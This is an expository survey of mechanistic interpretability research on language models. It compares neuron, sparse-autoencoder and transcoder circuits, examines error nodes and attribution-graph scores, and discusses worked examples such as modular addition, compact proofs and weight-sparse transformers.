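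Neurons are different because each one applies a non-linear function to its own input. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, and each outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their activations are $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(1.41, 0)$, the neurons leave them unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The rotation changes the result, so the computation depends on the original axes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

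### Two hundred neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of axes changes the size of a circuit. They tested subject-verb agreement, where the model should, for example, give "have" a higher logit than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence structures, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then kept the highest-scoring units, set the others to their averages, and measured faithfulness (the share of the logit margin between the two verbs that remains) on 40 new pairs.

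They ran this test on the same feed-forward layers with two kinds of unit: the coordinates of a layer's output, and the activations of its neurons just before the matrix that turns them into that output. The circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates. They found a similar factor in Gemma 2 2B.

Arora, Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference, and their scores fit this hypothesis. Neuron scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a short list of top neurons covered more of the effect. The top output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the top neurons came from many depths.

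The scoring method mattered too. The first scores used integrated gradients, which average the gradient of the margin as a unit's activation moves from its value on one sentence to its value on the other. The team then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one gradient calculation. Like several of the path methods, RelP holds attention patterns, neuron gates and normalisation scales fixed and passes credit backwards through the remaining computation.

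The remaining computation is not quite linear, because a neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the activation is 6. A component that supplied both numbers would receive a credit of 6 through each, or 12 in total. RelP halves the credit at every such multiplication, so the total stays equal to the output.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's nearly 460,000 feed-forward neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. The improvement seems specific to fine-grained units. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are heads and whole feed-forward layers, RelP's average distance from the full model was 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method's.

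The figure of 200 depends on several choices about what to count. A neuron counts separately at each token position. In a larger circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, one neuron from layer 19 appears at the subject, at the preposition and at the last noun, so it counts three times. Attention layers run as normal and don't count toward the total. Because the neurons outside the circuit keep their average outputs, the 200 neurons account only for the choice between singular and plural, not for all the computation needed to produce a verb.

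Counting connections instead of neurons gives a much larger number. Arora, Wu and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and deleted the weakest connections between them. Their best method needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%.

### Learned features

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents one thing. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that neurons can be polysemantic even without overlap, if the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons' axes.

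Researchers therefore train separate networks to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions, called learned features, chosen from a learned set much larger than the vector's number of dimensions. A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored in 2024, predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few units are active at once. It can replace the original layer, so researchers don't have to trace each feature through that layer's many neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature that reads the stream at one layer can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and of every later one.

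Early results strongly favoured learned features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, with 64 features per dimension. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

However, by "neuron" they meant any coordinate of the vectors they studied, whether or not a non-linear function came before it. Much of the comparison was therefore with coordinates that have no special role in the architecture. Arora, Wu and colleagues used activations in Llama 3.1 8B and found that neuron circuits were only somewhat larger than SAE circuits under integrated gradients, and that RelP removed the remaining difference. In Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about four times as many features did not produce much smaller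 circuits.

Even this comparison may make the SAEs look better than they are, because their circuits could include an error term as a single unit, though an error term in Llama 3.1 8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

### What an error node holds

An SAE never reconstructs its target perfectly. If $x$ is the original vector, $v_i$ are the feature directions, $f_i$ are their activations and $b$ is a fixed bias, then

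$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. An error node treats $\epsilon$ as one more component. The projection onto the readout direction is linear, so the contributions add up exactly again:

$$r \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(r \cdot v_i) + r \cdot b + r \cdot \epsilon.$$

Like the sum over heads and layers, the sum over SAE features and the error term is exact by construction. It is exact even when the SAE is poor, because the error term contains whatever the features fail to reconstruct.

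A small error can also have a large effect on the margin. Suppose a layer writes $(10, 1)$, the SAE reconstructs $(10, 0)$, and the readout direction is $(0, 1)$. The error has about 1% of the squared length of the output but accounts for the layer's entire contribution to the margin. The features can therefore capture most of the vector and still mostly miss the direction that the margin depends on.

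Marks and colleagues tested how much Pythia-70M depended on the SAE errors, which made up 1% to 15% of the variance of its activations. Removing the error nodes of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any feature circuit could reach. Removing only the error nodes of the attention and feed-forward SAEs did less damage. This is probably because a residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything that earlier layers wrote, so removing its error can delete information from all of them.

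In another experiment, the researchers kept every error node and removed features instead. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's performance on the task. The errors in this model evidently carried information the features needed, but were not enough for the task without those features.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE errors have a great deal of structure, unlike random noise, which larger SAEs or some averaging might make harmless. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error vector. The map typically explained about half of the variance in the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. Predictions of the error's squared length alone were better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in most cases.

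Shrinkage can't fully explain why SAE errors are predictable. The SAE reconstructions in Gemma were about 10% too short, but if that were the only problem, the errors would point in the same direction as the activations. The predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations. Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

They also found that larger SAEs struggle on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, but the rest stayed about the same size at a fixed number of active features. This is some evidence that the predictable part contains features which a larger SAE would learn. The rest may be something SAEs cannot represent as a sparse sum of directions.

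Engels and colleagues compared the two parts by training a new SAE on each. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are modest. Both parts affect the model, including the one that larger SAEs don't seem to reduce. When the researchers replaced an activation with its reconstruction and then added back one part of the error, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size.

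### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues combined cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with the idea of fixing a model's non-linearities. They trained CLTs on an 18-layer model, with up to 10 million features, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. Replacing every feed-forward layer with the CLT gives a "replacement model". The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because it used only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

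Small reconstruction errors compound from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values recorded from the original model, and add an error node at each layer and token position. The logits match the original's exactly because of these corrections. Ameisen and colleagues stress that the two models could still reach the same output by different mechanisms, so they check their graphs by perturbing features and measuring whether the effects agree. The effects were generally consistent in kind, with some deviations.

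An attribution graph represents this local model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. An edge's weight is the activation of one feature multiplied by the strength of its linear effect on another, including effects through the fixed attention patterns. A feature's input is exactly the sum of the weights of its incoming edges. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the graph does not explain how the model computed them.

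Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The standard pruning procedure reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. This typically leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which researchers then group by hand.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each connect to features that promote the word's first letter, which connect to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show because the attention patterns are fixed, as in DePass.

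Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

### Two scores for the unexplained part

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK*, a preprint by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines both scores exactly.

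The calculation begins by ignoring the sign of every edge and dividing its size by the total for the node it leads into. Consider a graph with one embedding, one feature and one error node, all leading to a logit:

| Edge | Effect | Share of the receiving node's input |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to feature | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error to feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Feature to logit | 6 | 0.60 |
| Embedding to logit | 2 | 0.20 |
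| Error to logit | −2 | 0.20 |

The influence of one node on another is the sum of the weights of all paths between them, where a path's weight is the product of the shares along it. The replacement score is the total influence of the embeddings on the logit. Here the embedding's direct path has weight 0.20 and its path through the feature has weight $0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.45$, so the score is 0.65. The remaining 0.35 comes from the error node.

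The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from anything other than an error node, and $B_v$ is the influence of $v$ on the logit (with the logit itself counted as 1), then

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_v f_v}{\sum_v B_v}.$$

The sum covers nodes that have inputs. In the example, the logit has a share of 0.80 and an influence of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.75 and an influence of 0.60, so the score is $(1 \times 0.80 + 0.60 \times 0.75)/1.60 = 0.78$. This score differs from circuit completeness, which concerns components missing from a circuit.

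Both scores ignore signs, so neither is a share of the logit. With signs included, the effects on the logit add up to 6. The error node contributes −2 directly and 1.5 through the feature, which nets to −0.5, or about −8% of the total. Without signs, the two contributions don't cancel, so the error node's share of the influence is 35%. A graph can therefore have small net errors and still depend heavily on error nodes.

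Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, differing in the rule for which features are active, and scored their graphs on the same 100 prompts. Their own method, Cross-Layer TopK, allows 360 active features per token, spread in any way across the 36 layers, while the per-layer version always has ten in each layer.

| CLT | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
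|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Even with the best CLT, about 38% of the influence on the logit starts at error nodes. The completeness score is much higher because it measures the small loss at each node separately, whereas the replacement score counts only paths that start from the prompt, so losses accumulate along each path. Losing about 10% at each of five steps leaves $0.902^5 \approx 0.60$, which is close to the replacement score.

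The JumpReLU version has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence. So a graph with more units can score better even if those units reconstruct the model less well.

Zhuo and colleagues also kept only prompts where the model's top guess was correct, the correct token was fairly rare and had not appeared earlier in the prompt, and the model was not too confident. The scores therefore don't measure how well the graphs cover the model's mistakes or its copying from earlier text.

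Both scores also take the attention patterns as given, and they count influence through a feature as explained even if no one knows what the feature represents. They don't test whether the CLT follows the same steps as the model. In Cross-Layer TopK, layer 3 has an average of 13.8 active features and the last layer has 0.9, because earlier features reconstruct much of the last layers' output. A direct edge from an early feature could replace several steps in the original model, and a high score would not show that this had happened.

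### Complete units or readable ones

A graph of all the model's original neurons would have no error nodes, so it would score 1 on both measures, but it would be useless to a reader who couldn't tell what the neurons were for. Neurons do have practical advantages, since they need no extra training and are available at every stage of the model's own training.

Neurons vary in how easy they are to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", matching the groups that earlier research had found with CLT features in a different model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. On most of 50 questions of this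 type, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that some neurons have clear roles, but those 23 were hand-picked, and the other 234 are harder to account for. The neurons in the agreement circuit are more typical. The layer-19 neuron that appears at three positions is negative for plural subjects in English and positive for Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". The highest-scoring neuron is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Both neurons have an obvious connection to grammar but no simple description. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

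People seem to find learned features easier to understand. Crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated them significantly more interpretable than neurons, although those "neurons" again included arbitrary coordinates. Ameisen and colleagues consider the improvement large enough to justify training CLTs, but they note that the rest of their method also works with neurons.

A readable feature is not necessarily one that the model uses. Shi, Li and colleagues cite research in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Making a circuit readable can also reduce how much of the model's behavior it accounts for. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised their threshold until 86 nodes remained, some of them error nodes. The circuit showed a sensible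 procedure for finding the subject's grammatical number and carrying it past a relative clause to the verb, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

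## Whether few contributions mean an understood mechanism

As the agreement circuit in Pythia-70M shows, a circuit can be small and readable and still miss most of a model's behaviour. Someone who concludes from a short list of contributions that they understand a mechanism is relying on a longer argument:

1. A few components supply most of the logit.
2. Those components cause the output.
3. We can state what each of them does.
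4. The remaining components don't matter for the behaviour.
5. Therefore, we know the mechanism.

Evidence for one premise says little about the others, so each needs its own test.

### A short list of causes

In Oskin's GPT-2-style model, a median of 53 neurons and attention channels supply 90% of the net contribution to a confident prediction. The count depends little on the exact threshold. In the models where he varied it, lowering the threshold to 80% cut the count by about a fifth, and raising it to 99% added about a fifth.

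But a low count can also mean that the model has learned very little. Oskin trained eight copies of a model that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data, and three of them turned out badly. In the worst copy, a single component supplied 90% of the contribution. That copy's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, was 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the five good copies. Its predictions may well have a short and correct explanation, but the count is low because the model does so little, so it doesn't show that anyone understands the model well.

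The best evidence that the main contributors cause the output is that removing them changes the prediction far more often than removing random components. But the size of a component's contribution is a poor guide to how much it matters. The later half of Oskin's model contributes about twice as much directly to the output as the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 contributors from the later half changed 32% of predictions, only slightly more than the 29% for the earlier half.

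The list also leaves out components that influence the output through other components. About a quarter of the model's components are not among the strongest contributors to any prediction. When Oskin ranked components by their effect on the top contributors instead of on the logit, a third of the highest-ranked came from this group.

### Naming what a component writes and reads

Oskin tried to name the components of his model in two ways, by what they write and by what they read.

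To name components by what they write, one researcher recorded the main contributors to each of 1.5 million predictions. A component counted as named if it was a main contributor at least 20 times and the tokens it contributed to were more closely related than a random set of equally common tokens. Of the 46,080 components, 57% met the first condition and 84% of those met the second, so 48% of all components counted as named.

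The resulting categories are mostly grammatical, such as first names, negated auxiliary verbs and units of measurement. Only 0.1% of components write a single token.

Naming a component in this sense includes stating how much it contributes, such as a seventh of the total push towards "dogs". Oskin checked these amounts by deleting components and measuring how far the prediction fell. Deleting components credited with less than 5% of the push lowered the prediction by about a third of a logit, compared with about 0.8 logits for those credited with 5% to 15% and more than 2 for those above 15%. The correlation between a component's credited share and the drop was 0.60. This is decent evidence that the amounts are real, but it doesn't explain why a component is active on one prompt and not on another.

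To understand a mechanism, we need to know what activates its components. Oskin used each neuron's weights to predict which 8 of 512 common tokens would activate it most, then inserted the tokens into real texts to see which ones actually did. On average, he got nearly five of the eight right, while random guesses would almost always get none. The predictions were worse further down the list. When he predicted the top 256 tokens, his predictions were less accurate than random guesses.

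Only 28% of a typical neuron's response was to tokens that form an obviously related group. Oskin defends the other 72% by arguing that his measure of relatedness mainly detects words that can replace one another, so it would miss words connected in some other way, such as things that have corners. The neurons also responded fairly consistently to these other tokens in new texts, so the responses aren't just noise. But a consistent response that nobody can describe doesn't satisfy the third premise.

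Descriptions of neurons are also scarce in the early layers, where they would be most useful for tracing a computation back to its start. In the last layer, 95% of neurons were main contributors often enough for Oskin to characterise what they write, compared with 1% or 2% in the first few layers.

### Naming groups of neurons

A group of neurons may have a clear function even if the individual neurons don't. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for such groups without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They describe the search in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a preprint from the interpretability company Goodfire.

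For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to find the five most influential neurons in each layer, looking only at the last token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community explained a prompt, for a given set of layers, if it passed three tests:

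- Removing the community from those layers substantially changed the model's predicted probabilities.
- Removing nearly all the feed-forward neurons in those layers did too.
- Keeping the community and removing the other neurons in those layers left the probabilities nearly the same. (The tests also kept a few neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts.)

After the word "an", one community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel. The researchers measured its effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the generally influential neurons, but removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053.

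This function is about as clear as any in a large language model, and the group is more informative than its individual members. In a test on only the community's neurons, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated.

At least one community explained at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled communities. When a single community had to explain at least twelve layers at once, coverage fell to 3.3%. The other layers and all the attention heads ran normally, so even on these prompts the communities explain only part of the computation. Shilov and colleagues say their method may have missed many communities, so 10.3% isn't an upper limit on how much of the model works this way.

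Shilov and colleagues used a language model to label what the communities do. It put 42% of them under common phrases, such as "each other", 20% under suppressing particular tokens, and only 4% under retrieving information or computing something. The researchers warn that some labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

We can label a group of neurons accurately without knowing how it works. For example, one community of 42 neurons is necessary for multiplication, but we don't know how those neurons multiply. The model correctly completes "799 = 17 x" with 47, but outputs 43 without the community.

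### A remainder that is mostly linear

Oskin also investigated what the rest of the model is doing while a few dozen components supply most of the logit. He used the same linear maps that had served as reference values in his search for small sets. Each map is a matrix $A$ that predicts the residual stream after a layer from the stream before it, and he tested it at positions he had not used for fitting. If $\Delta_p$ is what the layer adds at position $p$, and $u_p$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction the matrix predicts, the score is

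$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_p (\Delta_p \cdot u_p)^2}{\sum_p \lVert \Delta_p \rVert^2}}.$$

The median score over the layers was 0.74, so Oskin says that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of its input. But the score involves a square root, so 0.74 corresponds to about 55% of the squared length, which is closer to what people usually mean by the share of variance explained. The score also measures only whether the matrix predicts the right direction for what the layer adds, not the right length.

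When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the matrix's prediction, the model still chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases. Models often work well even without a whole layer, so this result is limited evidence that the matrix is accurate. When the maps alone replaced every component at a position, they gave the right token only about a quarter of the time.

The map could reasonably count as an explanation, because it works on new text and has about 590,000 numbers, a twelfth as many as the weights of the layer it approximates. Oskin suggests that the linear part is mostly upkeep, which moves information between layers and keeps the stream organised. If so, we could mention it only once when explaining a prediction.

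But a linear map can carry the answer itself, as in the tuned lens, so it isn't necessarily upkeep. Oskin's matrices also describe everything a layer adds, without separating the remainder from the main contributors. The part they fail to predict could still decide the margin, just as a small SAE error can. The matrices summarise what the layers do on average, but they don't explain which components do it or why.

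Oskin also tested whether the remainder stores information for later tokens. He kept only the main contributors at one position and removed everything else there, which raised the loss on the next 16 tokens by 0.09. Keeping an equally large random set instead raised it by 0.07. Both tests removed nearly everything at the position, so the similarity of their results is weak evidence about the remainder. The small increases in loss are better evidence that later tokens depend little on the remainder.

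Some of the remaining contributions support rival tokens. Across six models, the runner-up in a close choice received a net push 63% to 84% as large as the winner's. If the behaviour to be explained is the choice of one token over another, a list of components that support the winner is incomplete without these contributions.

### Modular addition

The best example of a network that researchers understand is much smaller. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the logit for each possible answer $c$ to $a + b$ is approximately

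$$z_c \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

The network represents each number as a set of angles and adds numbers by adding angles. At the right answer, every cosine is 1. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. An answer that is off by 8, for example, has a cosine of 0.998 at frequency 14, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost a full turn of 113. But a wrong answer rarely has a high cosine at all five frequencies. With equal weights, the cosines sum to 5 for the right answer and only 1.4 for the answer that is off by 8.

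With just five fitted weights, the formula explains 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits. Since a good fit might still miss what the network depends on, Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network's computation:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the logits with the formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove everything from the logits except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
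| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network can't do the task without these directions. Removing everything else improves its performance. The 5% of variance that the formula misses therefore does have an effect, but it only slightly lowers the probability the network gives the right answer.

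All five steps of the argument are well supported here. We know what causes the output, what each part contributes and what happens when the rest is removed. Nanda and colleagues also traced the angles back through the neurons and attention heads to the embeddings, so the formula is more than a summary of the outputs.

Explaining this one small network took a lot of manual work, and the explanation may not apply to others trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how two-layer networks combine these frequencies into an exact answer, and why training finds them.

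Some evidence suggests that language models use similar mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues report that Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, including in questions about months and hours. These neurons also fall into groups with different periods.

### What the unexplained part costs in a proof

An ablation tests only one value for the unexplained part. A stricter test assumes the unexplained part does as much harm as possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to turn explanations into proofs of a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

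The difference between the tests can be large. Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a margin of 4.5, and ten unexplained components each raise or lower the margin by 0.5. The answer is wrong only if all ten lower it. If they vary independently, with both directions equally likely, this happens on about one prompt in 1,000. But a proof that can't rule out this combination must allow for it on every prompt, so it can't guarantee any accuracy.

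Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no feed-forward layers. The mechanism is simple, with the head attending more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of operations |
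|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same simplifications with cruder limits on the error | 0.0003% | $2^{22}$ |

Proving a model's accuracy by trying every input requires no understanding of the model. The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the compute, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs that use even less compute give much weaker guarantees, even though the models are just as accurate.

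The unexplained parts are tiny by ordinary standards. One direction in the attention scores is about 620 times stronger than the next. Zeroing the part of the scores that depends on position changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so anyone relying on an ablation test would conclude that this part doesn't matter. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the small errors could in the worst case combine to orders of magnitude more than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

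A weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up in a neural network. If so, a person could understand everything that matters about a model and still be unable to prove much about it. They suggest that future work could assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. Assuming the worst errors is more appropriate for ruling out a rare failure, because components that usually cancel might not do so on the prompt where the failure would occur.

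Better explanations did lead to stronger proofs, since among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, describes the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, and cites follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025. But Gross and colleagues' own results come from models without feed-forward layers or normalisation, two components that cause many of the difficulties in real language models.

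### Models trained to have few connections

Researchers can train a model that has to use simple mechanisms, instead of searching for one in an ordinary model. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

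They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it when every other part of the model was set to its average. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. Removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

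One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues can explain what every part does, so the third premise holds for the whole circuit and not just for a few chosen components.

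Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used this to predict two mistakes. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two. The full model made both mistakes, and very long nested lists also caused the first mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

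These predictions are stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because faithfulness only tests a circuit on prompts like those used to find it. Gao and colleagues used their explanation to predict failures on a different kind of prompt.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same abilities, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The components of the bracket circuit also have hundreds of connections to the rest of the model that aren't part of the explanation. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

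*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models are interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. Zero weights are trivial to explain, so a percentage that included them would overstate the result.

Making an existing model sparser takes less compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every attention connection between two tokens. They then continued training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value.

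| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target for the sparse model | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying task, but only 9 in the sparse version. Across their tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

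The small loss in performance makes this approach far more practical than training a sparse model from scratch. But the extra training may have changed how the model does the task, so an explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original. The training also leaves the feed-forward layers as dense as before. Draye and colleagues themselves warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

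### Many components with a short description

A mechanism can also involve many components and still be easy to describe. In the modular addition network, 433 of the 512 neurons each mostly follow a single frequency, and 44 of them share frequency 14. A list of the neurons' contributions would be long and change with every pair of numbers, but one line of mathematics describes what the neurons do together. In the bracket circuit, splitting the attention head's output by source position would give one small term per token, but the head can be described as taking an average because it gives roughly equal weight to every token so far.

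The number of large contributions depends on how a mechanism is divided among components. A regular mechanism can have a short explanation even when it is spread across many of them. Researchers understand the 433 neurons for modular addition far better than the 42 multiplication neurons in Llama.

A short description of a dense sum can mislead, since a well-chosen rotation can reduce any layer's contribution to a single coordinate. The five frequencies are better supported because the same ones work for all 12,769 pairs of numbers, they also appear in the embeddings and neurons, and removing them destroys the network's ability to add. A short description of a dense mechanism needs this kind of evidence at least as much as a short list of components does.

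Nobody knows how much of a large language model has a simple description. Nanda and colleagues knew the exact rule their network had learned, which made it easier to recognise the cosines it used. Most text follows no comparable rule, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
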